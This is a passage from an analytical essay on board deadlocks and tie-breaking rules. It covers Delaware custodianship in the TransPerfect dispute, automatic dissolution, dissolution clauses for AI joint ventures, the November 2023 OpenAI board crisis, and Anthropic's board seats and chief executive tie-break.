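In Great Britain, the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court wind up a company if it considers this "just and equitable". The company doesn't have to be insolvent or equally owned. In 1916 the Court of Appeal upheld the winding-up of Yenidje Tobacco, a profitable company whose two directors communicated only through the company secretary. The judges treated the company as if it were a partnership. A court can refuse if the applicant is unreasonably failing to use another remedy, so a fair offer to buy the applicant's shares may defeat the case. The British test covers more situations than Delaware's two sections, but its outcomes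 are harder to predict.

Both Delaware sections, 226 and 273, also seem to apply to nonprofits. Section 114 of the Delaware Code extends most of the corporation law to corporations without shares, with "members" in place of shareholders, and its list of exceptions does not include either section. If the nonprofit is a charity, the applicant must send a copy of the application to the state's Attorney General within a week.

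The right to apply to the court belongs to members, but many nonprofits have a board that chooses its own successors and no separate membership. It may be unclear who could apply in that case, so the charter should name somebody. Section 273 would fit only a nonprofit with two equal members, such as a testing institute founded by two AI developers. A nonprofit without voting members can dissolve itself by a majority vote of the directors in office, which an evenly split board can't reach. In England and Wales, the Attorney General can ask a court to wind up a charitable company.

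### TransPerfect: four years from petition to sale

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992, while they were business students living together in New York. Elting held 50 of the 100 shares, Shawe held 49, and his mother, Shirley Shawe, held one, which allowed the company to describe itself as majority-owned by women. Shawe treated his mother's share as his own. The bylaws provided for three directors unless the shareholders set another number, but from 2007 Elting and Shawe were the only directors.

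The company was profitable and had more than 3,500 employees, but its founders, Shawe and Elting, who had once been engaged, blocked each other's decisions on hiring, pay, offices and acquisitions. Shawe also read Elting's emails and had her mail intercepted. Acquisitions had usually supplied 16.5% to 20% of annual revenue, but the company made none after 2013.

Elting petitioned for a custodian on May 23, 2014. She also brought a claim under section 273 but had to withdraw it because Shirley Shawe's single share gave the company a third shareholder.

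In November Elting asked for a temporary custodian to break ties until the trial. Bouchard (2014) refused on December 3 in *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, because she had not shown that the company needed one for its immediate protection. She had listed eight deadlocked questions, including whether to audit the accounts, whether to dismiss senior managers and whether to pay out profits. Many had already lasted months, so he thought they could wait until the February trial. A shareholder who puts up with a deadlock for a long time may thus find it harder to get emergency help.

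After a six-day trial, Bouchard appointed Robert Pincus, a corporate lawyer, to mediate. The mediation failed, and on August 13, 2015, the judge ordered Pincus to sell the company. Bouchard had considered leaving the founders to resolve the dispute themselves, but their feud was driving away staff and worrying customers. He also decided against making Pincus a permanent third director, because the founders were fairly young and the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. Pincus instead served as a third director until the sale, with a vote on any significant matter that divided the founders.

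Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the sale order in *Shawe v. Elting* on February 13, 2017. Shawe's main objection was that section 226 did not permit the sale, but Seitz (2017), writing for the majority, said he had raised it too late. The majority also read the section as permitting the sale, because it says that a custodian does not liquidate the company "except when the Court shall otherwise order".

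Justice Valihura dissented, arguing that shares are a shareholder's personal property and that where Delaware law lets someone take them from an unwilling owner, as in a merger, the statute expressly authorizes it. Section 226 does not, and nobody could point to an earlier case under it in which a court had forced a sale over a shareholder's objection. She thought the judge had gone "too far too fast". Her reading would protect an owner from losing a healthy company because of a feud. But it would also have strengthened whichever founder was more willing to let the feud continue, since the court would have had less to threaten them with.

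Pincus ran an auction open to the founders and outsiders. His team approached about 97 firms. Elting joined an investor group whose bid was not competitive. The last two bidders were Shawe and H.I.G., an investment firm that owned TransPerfect's main competitor. H.I.G. bid slightly more in the final round, but Pincus expected better terms from Shawe, who would also keep nearly all the staff. According to *Transperfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus* (Traynor, 2022), Shawe paid $385 million for Elting's half, which valued the company at $770 million.

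Elting then asked the court to reject the sale. H.I.G. had made a late offer that would have brought her about $7.5 million more after tax. Bouchard (2018), in *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, approved the deal with Shawe and noted the irony that Elting was opposing the result of an auction she had requested. The case shows that an owner who asks a court to sell the company may not get to choose the buyer.

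The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order of Discharge*, which released Pincus from his duties, gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event | Months since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2014 | Elting asks for a custodian | 0 |
| December 3, 2014 | The court refuses a temporary custodian | 6 |
| August 13, 2015 | The court orders a sale and gives Pincus a deciding vote | 15 |
| July 18, 2016 | The court approves the method of sale | 26 |
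| February 13, 2017 | The Supreme Court upholds both orders | 33 |
| November 19, 2017 | Shawe agrees to buy Elting's half | 42 |
| May 7, 2018 | The sale closes | 47 |
| April 14, 2021 | The court discharges Pincus | 83 |

The founders had spent about $27 million on the litigation by July 2016 (Bouchard, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc.*, 2021). The court ordered Shawe to repay about $7.1 million of Elting's legal fees because he had destroyed evidence and lied under oath. It later awarded Pincus $3.2 million for work between May 2019 and December 2020, most of which arose because Shawe and the company sued him and contested his bills. *TransPerfect's 'Regurgitated' Skadden Fee Challenge Rejected* (Bloomberg Government, August 2023) reported that another judge had dismissed the company's latest objections to his fees.

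Nobody seems to have published a neutral estimate of what the TransPerfect custodianship cost. TransPerfect (2021) put it at well over $50 million, and the company has elsewhere blamed the court for more than $250 million in fees and expenses. Both figures warrant caution because Shawe, who owns nearly all of the company, has fought the court for years.

The TransPerfect dispute was unusually bitter, and most owners would settle sooner. But the company waited 15 months for someone who could break a tie, while the two developers with a faulty safeguard had 72 hours. A court might act faster in an emergency, but Bouchard took 15 days after the hearing to decide that TransPerfect's problems could wait. After four years, one founder bought out the other, which a buy-sell clause could have achieved in months.

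### Automatic dissolution as a threat

Owners can avoid waiting for a court by agreeing in advance that the company will dissolve if they don't resolve a deadlock by a set deadline. They hope that both would rather compromise than lose the business. How well this works depends on what each owner would have left after dissolution.

Suppose two AI developers expect their joint venture to earn $100 million, which they will share equally. If the venture is dissolved, the first can take back its model and earn $45 million alone. The second has only servers to rent out, and would earn $15 million. Dissolution would cost them $40 million in total, so both have a reason to agree, but the first would lose only $5 million while the second would lose $35 million.

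The first developer can therefore use the deadline to reopen the deal. The second is better off accepting anything above $15 million than letting the venture end. If they evenly split the $40 million gain from staying together, the first gets $65 million and the second $35 million, although they own equal shares.

The terms of the break-up can correct some of this. If the second developer would keep a license to the model and could earn $35 million with it, the same calculation gives $55 million and $45 million. But dissolution would then waste only $20 million, so the threat of it would put less pressure on both developers to settle.

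Israel's parliament, the Knesset, dissolves automatically if it doesn't pass a budget within three months of the start of the financial year, and the country then holds an election. Until a budget passes, the government can spend one twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

In May 2020, after three inconclusive elections, Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz formed a government in which each could block the other. Netanyahu was to be prime minister until November 2021, when Gantz would replace him. They had agreed on a two-year budget, but Netanyahu then insisted on one for 2020 alone. The government's first budget deadline was in August, and the Knesset postponed it to December.

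The deadline put more pressure on Gantz. Under the coalition agreement, he would have become caretaker prime minister if the Knesset had dissolved early for most other reasons, but a missed budget left Netanyahu in office. Netanyahu could therefore avoid handing over power by missing the deadline. Polls also suggested that Gantz's party would lose most of its seats in an election.

In the end both leaders supported a second, short postponement, but members of both their parties rebelled and the bill lost 49 to 47. The Knesset dissolved when the deadline passed at midnight on December 22, and Israel held its fourth election in two years on March 23, 2021. An automatic rule can take effect even when the leaders on both sides want to stop it, if they can't get enough votes.

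Gantz never got his turn as prime minister, but Netanyahu lost the office too, in June 2021, when his opponents formed a coalition of eight parties. They disagreed about a great deal and had a tiny majority, but they passed a budget in November, before their own deadline. The threat of dissolution may have helped, since an election could have returned Netanyahu to power. Such a threat seems to work better when everyone fears dissolution than when one side can benefit from it.

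Automatic dissolution is riskier for a company than for the Knesset. Israel elects a new parliament, which may break the deadlock, but a dissolved joint venture ends permanently. For a joint safety body, the threat of dissolution may be counterproductive, because a member that never wanted common testing standards could end them by refusing to agree on a budget. Automatic dissolution is best kept for ventures that both owners could leave on similar terms, with a final period to resolve the deadlock before it takes effect.

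### What a dissolution clause has to settle

A dissolution clause should first settle who owns the technology. Unlike a factory, an AI model can be copied in full, so each partner could leave with one. Either could then release the model without the agreement previously required, even if they deadlocked because the other thought it was too dangerous. The clause could instead require the partners to delete the model, or to leave it with a custodian until it passes agreed tests. It should also cover earlier versions, training code and unfinished models.

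The clause should treat data separately, since customers may have supplied it for the venture's use only, and privacy law may prevent either owner from keeping it. The clause should also state who keeps the records of safety tests and accidents. Both owners may need these records if they continue working on similar models, so copying them is usually better than dividing them.

The owners also have to decide who may hire the staff and whether either owner may compete for the customers. In the TransPerfect sale, Pincus wanted the power to stop the selling founder from competing with the company. Bouchard refused because the founders had not shown that any such restriction already existed, and the company had to be sold as it was. A drafter who wants this restriction therefore has to put it in the contract. Safety staff are a special case because a model that stays in use needs people who understand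 its faults.

Some duties should outlast the venture, including confidentiality, security and the duty to report newly discovered dangers. Under Delaware law a dissolved corporation continues for at least three years, but only to deal with lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute the rest. It can't continue its old business, which for an AI developer probably includes running a model for customers. The clause should therefore name whoever will take over the model, or set a date for turning it off. If people have already downloaded the model, somebody still has to receive reports of problems and publish warnings.

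Finally, the clause should name a neutral person to supervise the wind-down. Otherwise the deadlocked directors may have to agree on each sale, and can deadlock again. A Delaware court can appoint a receiver for a dissolved company, but somebody has to apply first. The supervisor needs authority to take a model offline, money set aside for the work, and protection against lawsuits from the owners. Pincus had legal immunity because a court had appointed him, and the company and a fund that both founders had paid into covered his costs. A supervisor chosen by contract would need the contract to provide similar protection.

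## What the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 shows

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. Four of the six directors had voted for the dismissal, so the vote was not a tie. The board had been stuck before the vote because it could not agree on new directors. It was stuck again afterwards because, although it had the legal authority to choose a chief executive, it could not run the company without employees and an investor who wanted Altman back.

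Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that a federal judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026. The outcome did not depend on whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, and the witnesses were recalling events from years earlier.

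### Three empty seats

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft, the largest investor, committed $13 billion, but the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one company in the group, opens by warning that the mission comes before profit and that there may never be any profit.

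OpenAI's directors chose one another. The bylaws in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, make the directors the nonprofit's only members. Only members can elect directors, and they can remove one with or without cause. A majority can do so in writing, without a meeting and without telling the others. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* also reports that bylaws from January 2016 let a majority add or remove directors. The 2017 bylaws cap the board at seven, so OpenAI must have amended them before it had nine directors, and it may have changed other clauses too.

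Departures in 2023 cut the board from nine directors to six, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 25 people and published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Three of the six were founders who worked at the company: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University; and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

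Some directors clashed with Altman over who should fill the three empty seats. It is unclear whether the board ever formally voted on a candidate. Electing one would have taken four of the six votes, so either the three founders or the three independents could have blocked any candidate by voting together.

The seats stayed empty by default, which favored anyone who wanted Altman out. Removing him would have taken five votes on a full board of nine, but it took four on a board of six. Sutskever had been considering the removal for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025, Musk's opponents asked him about the journalist Keach Hagey's statement that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow it. He confirmed this and said he had meant a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The board had such a majority after the departures. He denied having planned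 the removal before then, because it had not seemed feasible.

The balance of the board could have shifted the other way in October 2023. Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic, a rival developer, for delaying a product release, and Altman thought the paper could harm OpenAI. People with knowledge of the conversations told The New York Times that he then called other directors and said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called this "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations differently.

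McCauley's opinion mattered because removing Toner would also have taken four votes. Sutskever testified that he had, at least at one point, supported Toner's departure, so the founders may have had three votes and needed one independent. With Toner gone, the founders would have held three of the five remaining seats, enough to choose who filled the vacancies. Instead, Sutskever gave the independents a fourth vote.

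### What the four directors had against Altman

Toner said the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, reporting from the trial). She described "a pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, rather than a single decisive act. McCauley testified to similar concerns, including resistance to oversight (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

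At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to the directors by disappearing email. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whose testimony supports part of it. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

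The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had not spoken to several of the people it described, because he believed what Murati told him. One allegation concerned whether the new GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a review body that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Sutskever did not know whether the model had been reviewed. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not changed his mind about Altman.

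### Six days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted one by one on a 15-minute video call to dismiss Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document, signed by all four, that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The four worked in secret because they feared that Altman would rally his allies if he found out.

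The bylaws appear to have allowed four directors to do this lawfully without telling the other two. In general, a Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents. But the four could first have used their majority as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, leaving only directors who agreed. It is unclear whether they acted in that order.

At about noon on Friday, November 17, the board told Altman that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board removed Brockman as chair but let him keep his job. He resigned the same day and had not known that the board would meet, according to his post, cited by Fortune (2023).

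About 15 executives then demanded an explanation. The directors said Altman had lied to them but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The executives said they would all leave unless the board resigned that night.

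Shortly before 8 a.m. on Saturday, November 18, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilize the company. Later that day, Murati told the board she could not remain interim chief executive. The directors began to discuss Altman's return, on the condition that new directors who could control him joined the board.

The directors also held a call with Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner has publicly denied this and denied arranging the call. Both accounts agree that the call took place, and the talks ended without a merger.

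Altman's side told the directors to resign by 10 a.m. on Sunday, November 19. They did not, and the two sides negotiated all day over the next board, whether Altman would sit on it, and whether a law firm should review his conduct. Time reported that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but would not do so formally. That evening they appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman and invited other OpenAI employees to join them.

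On Monday, November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Field puts the eventual count at more than 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and apologized in public. He later gave his reason in court: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (quoted in Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

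On Tuesday, November 21, D'Angelo suggested Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as a director, and Altman liked the idea. By late that night they had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and accepted an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer.

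### A majority that could not run the company

The board could reach a decision throughout the crisis, even after Sutskever changed sides. With Altman and Brockman gone, it had four directors, and the three independent directors were a majority.

| Board | Votes needed | Votes against Altman | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, if his supporters had filled the three empty seats | 5 | 4 | He stays |
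| Six, if Sutskever had voted with the other founders | 4 | 3 | He stays |
| Six, as it happened | 4 | 4 | He goes |
| Four, after Sutskever's reversal | 3 | 3 | The board can still refuse to take him back |

The stand-off with the staff resembled the one at Arm China, where the board voted to remove a chief executive who kept the company's seal. OpenAI's directors also could not carry out their decision, because any chief executive they appointed would have run a company whose staff were about to leave.

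The employees and Microsoft also needed the board, because only the sitting directors could lawfully reinstate Altman and elect their own successors. If the staff had left, OpenAI would have kept its contracts and its models. This probably explains why the directors won some concessions even though nearly everyone at the company had turned against them.

Besides money, Microsoft could bargain with the computing power on which OpenAI's models ran. Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft could withhold it and reported, citing anonymous sources, that investors planned to press for this. Microsoft could also offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them.

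### Could an odd number of seats or a casting vote have helped?

OpenAI's board had an odd number of seats in early 2023 but still ended up with six directors. To restore an odd number, the directors had to fill a seat, and they could not agree on an appointment. A rule letting a named outsider fill any seat left empty for, say, 60 days would have resolved that dispute, which the size of the board alone could not do. A seventh director's vote would not have prevented the dismissal either, since four votes are a majority of seven as well as of six.

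Brockman, one of Altman's closest allies, chaired the board. If the chair had held a casting vote, and Sutskever had sided with his fellow founders on appointments, the three could have filled every empty seat. The four directors who later dismissed Altman would then have been one vote short of a majority. The casting vote would have ended the dispute over seats, but it would also have given the chief executive's side control of the board that was supposed to supervise him. If D'Angelo, the lead independent director, had held the casting vote instead, the independent directors would have gained control.

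Neither device could help after the dismissal, because there was no tie to break. But once Sutskever joined the other three directors, the four had enough votes to fill the three empty seats, a power they did not use. They could have faced the executives on Friday afternoon with seven directors, some of them perhaps experienced in running large organizations. Approaching candidates might have alerted Altman, which is a good reason to agree on a reserve list while directors are still on good terms.

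### Could an outsider have decided?

An arbiter would have suited the dispute over board seats, and could have chosen from lists of candidates proposed by each side. Under enough pressure, the two sides accepted Taylor quickly and settled on Summers within a day of his name coming up, so there were candidates acceptable to both. Each side might have been choosier in the summer, though, when it had less to lose.

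The dismissal raised the separate questions of whether Altman had misled the board and whether he should return. An outsider can investigate the first. OpenAI's new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to do so, and the firm began work on December 8, 2023. OpenAI published a summary of the findings 91 days later, on March 8, 2024. The stand-off had lasted less than a week, so an inquiry of that length starting on November 17 would have finished long after the staff had gone.

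An inquiry before the vote would have been more useful. The directors could also have put Altman on leave during the inquiry, and leave would have been easier to reverse than a dismissal. His supporters might have revolted anyway, but they would have known when to expect an answer.

No arbiter could have decided the second question, because the people who mattered most had not agreed to accept the arbiter's decision. If an arbiter had ruled for the board, the employees could still have resigned. Microsoft, by contrast, already had contracts with OpenAI, and these could have required it to keep supplying computing power during a change of leadership. A promise by Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's staff would have been harder to enforce, because California law restricts agreements that stop people from changing employers.

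### Buyouts, dissolution and the courts

A buy-sell clause could not have applied to either dispute, because the directors had nothing to sell. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, as filed in 2017, gives the nonprofit no stock and reserves its property for charitable purposes.

Microsoft's job offer threatened to do some of what a buyout does, because Microsoft could have hired most of the people who made OpenAI valuable without paying the nonprofit anything. OpenAI's directors could not respond by buying at the same price, as an owner can under a one-price clause. Nadella later testified that he had wanted to "hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

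Automatic dissolution would have been far too severe a penalty for leaving three seats empty. It would also have put more pressure on the directors than on Altman and the staff, who could have continued building AI at Microsoft. The directors had no such alternative, and the certificate would have required them to give the nonprofit's remaining assets to another charity or to a government. Neither side could have taken the company itself because, as *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains, charitable assets must stay devoted to charitable purposes whether a board dissolves the charity or changes its purposes.

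A custodian appointed by a Delaware court might have broken a tie over the board seats, but it is unclear whether anyone could have applied for one. The bylaws make the directors members, who have the right to apply, but the certificate in the same filing says the corporation "shall not have any members". A judge would have had to decide which document to follow. After the dismissal, an application would have been pointless because the remaining directors could still pass a motion and a custodian can't order employees to stay.

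### What nobody had settled beforehand

The directors had chosen Murati as interim chief executive but had not secured her support. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought this was largely Murati's job, since her complaints had helped cause the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she herself could sway the outcome.

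That is one side's view of Murati, but whether or not it is accurate, the directors should have found out before the vote whether she would defend the decision to the staff, and who would take over if she would not. Her successor, Shear, lasted no longer than she did. He threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft had no agreed right to a warning, and was warned only minutes before the announcement, when Murati phoned its chief technology officer. Nadella then called D'Angelo, who said there was nothing nefarious but gave no details. In court, Nadella called the handling "amateur city" and said a director should have contacted him beforehand.

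The directors had a reason for secrecy, but it was much weaker once they had voted on Thursday afternoon. They did not tell Altman until noon on Friday. Calling Nadella that morning would have given them a few hours to explain their decision to the one outsider who could offer every employee a job. The call could not have undone the vote, even if Nadella had told Altman at once.

The board also had not decided what to tell the staff. An outside lawyer advised the directors to limit their public comments, so for days the board's only explanation to employees was one sentence about candor. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told them in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's safety practices, which made the board's silence harder to understand.

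The last gap was that the board had set no terms for Altman's return. On Friday it announced that it had no confidence in him, and on Saturday it was discussing his reinstatement. It had never stated which facts would justify reinstating him, who would establish them, or whether he would get his board seat back. The board ended up negotiating these points while the staff were preparing to leave.

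WilmerHale found that the board had acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding does not show that the directors acted wrongly, because the 2017 bylaws let members remove a director without cause. The lack of a written standard for dismissal also makes their decision hard to judge.

### Who or what was at fault

Critics of Sam Altman, the dismissed chief executive, can argue that the board did its duty but lacked backing. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board should not tolerate unreliable information from its chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. He was a paid witness for Elon Musk's side, and his conclusions about OpenAI assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts they alleged.

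WilmerHale's support for the directors carries more weight because it worked for a committee of the board that replaced them. It concluded that their public statement had described their reasons accurately. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor, the new chair, said the review had found that they acted in good faith. The review also found that the dismissal did not arise from concern about product safety. This may still be consistent with the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, which was about whether Altman had told the truth about a safety review, not whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale dealt with that complaint.

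One can accept that the directors were within their rights and still think they used their power badly. WilmerHale found that they rushed, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond, and that they did not expect to destabilize the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", a surprising misjudgment for someone who worked with them every day.

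The defense of the board's speed is that a slower process might never have reached a vote. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". That concern may justify not warning Altman before the vote, but it doesn't explain why the directors failed to check the memo with the witnesses it named, or why they had so little to tell the staff after the vote.

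A more pessimistic reading is that no board could have won. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, in the Harvard Law Review, similarly predicts that structures meant to restrain AI companies will give way to commercial interests. The directors controlled the votes, but other people supplied the money, computing power and labor. McCauley said she had joined a board "structured to resist pressure from investors", but in November 2023 investors had enough influence without board votes.

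The employees' motives are harder to establish than this reading implies. Some had a financial stake in the company, but others may have trusted Altman, resented the lack of an explanation, or signed because everyone around them had. Sutskever's equity was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal, two days before he changed sides, he had not been worried about losing it. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he had also risked that stake by voting to dismiss Altman.

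We can't tell from the crisis whether the board's structure or the way the board used it was to blame. The case against the structure would be much stronger if the board had checked the evidence, secured Murati's support, briefed Microsoft and explained itself to the staff, and had still lost. A drafter can use the bylaws to set how seats are filled and who succeeds the chief executive, but only separate agreements can bind an investor, and no provision can make the staff stay.

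The directors' legal authority still gave them some bargaining power. Altman had wanted a seat on the board and, Time reported, a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. He got neither in the settlement and had to accept an investigation by people he did not control. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended, and three new directors joined at the same time. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo was still on the board by then.

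## What tie rules AI developers have now

OpenAI has rebuilt its governance since the crisis, and Anthropic has gone public with an unusual structure. At both companies, a body other than the ordinary shareholders chooses most or all of the directors. At Meta, Google and SpaceX, the shareholders choose the directors, but the founders hold so many votes that a split board matters less.

### Anthropic's seven seats

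Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its work affects and the public purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic completed its initial public offering on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Six weeks earlier, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who elected the board.

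| Seats | Who elected them | Directors on October 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and his sister Daniela Amodei (president) |
| 1 | Holders of preferred shares with votes | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its single special share lets it elect and remove four directors. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by October the trust had not replaced him.

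With six directors, Anthropic's board could tie. Its certificate of incorporation (its charter) let the chief executive break the tie, as long as he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. Because the rule was in the charter, it avoided the problem at Sempermed, where the casting vote was only in the bylaws.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust still elects four directors, but shareholders now elect the other three in a general vote. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the sale closed, covers who elects the directors but not what happens when they tie. Anyone relying on the chief executive's tie-break would therefore need to check that the new charter still contains it. The vacancy also needs checking, because KSL's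 *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from late October, names the same three trust-appointed directors and no fourth.

### What one empty seat does

The vacancy's effect under the old charter is easy to calculate with the Banzhaf measure, which is the probability that one director's vote changes the result if every pattern of votes is equally likely.

| Board | Chief executive decisive | Each other director decisive |
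|---|---|---|
| Seven directors | 20 of 64 (31%) | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| Six directors, no tie-break | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Six directors, chief executive breaks ties | 20 of 32 (63%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

On a full board, a director's vote is decisive when the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways they can vote. On a board of six where the chief executive breaks ties, his vote is decisive when two or three of the other five support a motion, which happens in 20 of the 32 ways they can vote. He needs only two allies to pass or block a motion. The other directors need four votes to pass a motion he opposes.

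The vacancy and the tie-break together doubled the chief executive's voting power. Without the tie-break, the vacancy would not have made him more powerful than his colleagues, as the middle row shows. The tie-break would rarely have mattered on a full board of seven, because a tie would require somebody to abstain or stay away.

The change looks larger if the trust's directors vote together. On a full board they have four votes out of seven and win every dispute with the other three directors. If one of them resigned and the seat stayed empty, they would have three votes out of six. Disputes between the two groups would then end in ties, which the chief executive, as one of the other three, would break in his own side's favor.

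That is the extreme case, because the trust chooses these directors but they are not its delegates, and Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan may disagree with one another more often than with Amodei. The three could also stay away from a meeting, since Delaware's default quorum for a seven-seat board is four, but that would stop all the board's business.

The trust can end this situation by filling its seat, as loops urged. It may need someone else's agreement, because one of its four seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner. Whoever gives that approval can keep the seat empty by withholding it.

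A supermajority rule can also limit the power that a majority of seats gives. loops describes earlier versions of the charter under which certain matters, listed in a private agreement, needed the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the directors. On a full board of seven, 61% means five directors, so four trust-appointed directors could not have approved those matters by themselves. The version in force in October 2026 no longer contained this rule.

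### Dismissing the chief executive

The exception for conflicts of interest presumably applies when the board votes on dismissing the chief executive. He would then be unable to break a tie, but he would keep his job because a tied motion fails.

Suppose the trust's directors all want to dismiss him and the other directors all want to keep him. Suppose also that Delaware's default rule applies, so a motion needs the votes of more than half of the directors present.

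| Who attends | Votes for dismissal | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven directors | 4 | 4 | He goes |
| Six, and he votes against | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| Six, and he abstains | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| Five, because he leaves the meeting | 3 | 3 | He goes |

With one seat empty, the result depends on whether he attends. If he does, a rule that only stops a director with a conflict from voting would leave him in his job, while a rule that also excludes him from the count of directors present would let the other five decide. Drafters who copy a standard conflict clause may not notice the difference.

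The old tie-break also applied only to a chief executive who was a director. If the board had appointed an outsider as interim chief executive, as OpenAI's did with Emmett Shear, nobody would have had a tie-break unless that person also joined the board. A board that has just dismissed its chief executive is probably more likely than usual to be divided.

### Should a chief executive break ties?

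The main argument for giving the chief executive the tie-break is speed. The chief executive already knows the company well, so the board doesn't have to find an arbiter and explain the business to them. It is also clear afterwards who made the decision.

A less obvious advantage is that the outcome no longer depends on the motion's wording. The chief executive's opinion prevails whether the motion is to release a model or withdraw it, so the other directors can't gain by waiting until the default favors them.

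The objection to this tie-break is that many of the disputes will be about the chief executive's own plans. If he proposes to release a model and half the board is not convinced, he can use the tie-break to overrule the people whose job is to supervise him. An exception for conflicts of interest probably wouldn't cover this. Lawyers usually say a director has a conflict when he stands to gain personally or has a competing duty, and a chief executive who simply believes in his own plan doesn't meet either condition.

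Accountability is also weaker than it appears. The main way to hold a chief executive to account for a bad decision is dismissal, but a board that ties over the decision may well tie over the dismissal too.

The tie-break seems reasonable for budgets and most appointments, since the board can correct a mistake later and a long delay does harm. It also makes sense for taking a model offline in an emergency, when there may be no time to ask anyone else. It is much harder to justify for releasing a model that half the directors consider dangerous. The company may lose customers by waiting, but the board can still release the model later.

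Giving the chair the tie-breaking vote, as British companies do by default, would change little at Anthropic because the chair is Daniela Amodei. Hastings, the lead independent director, would be more independent, but giving him the vote would favor the trust's side whenever the two groups disagreed.

### A tie among the trustees

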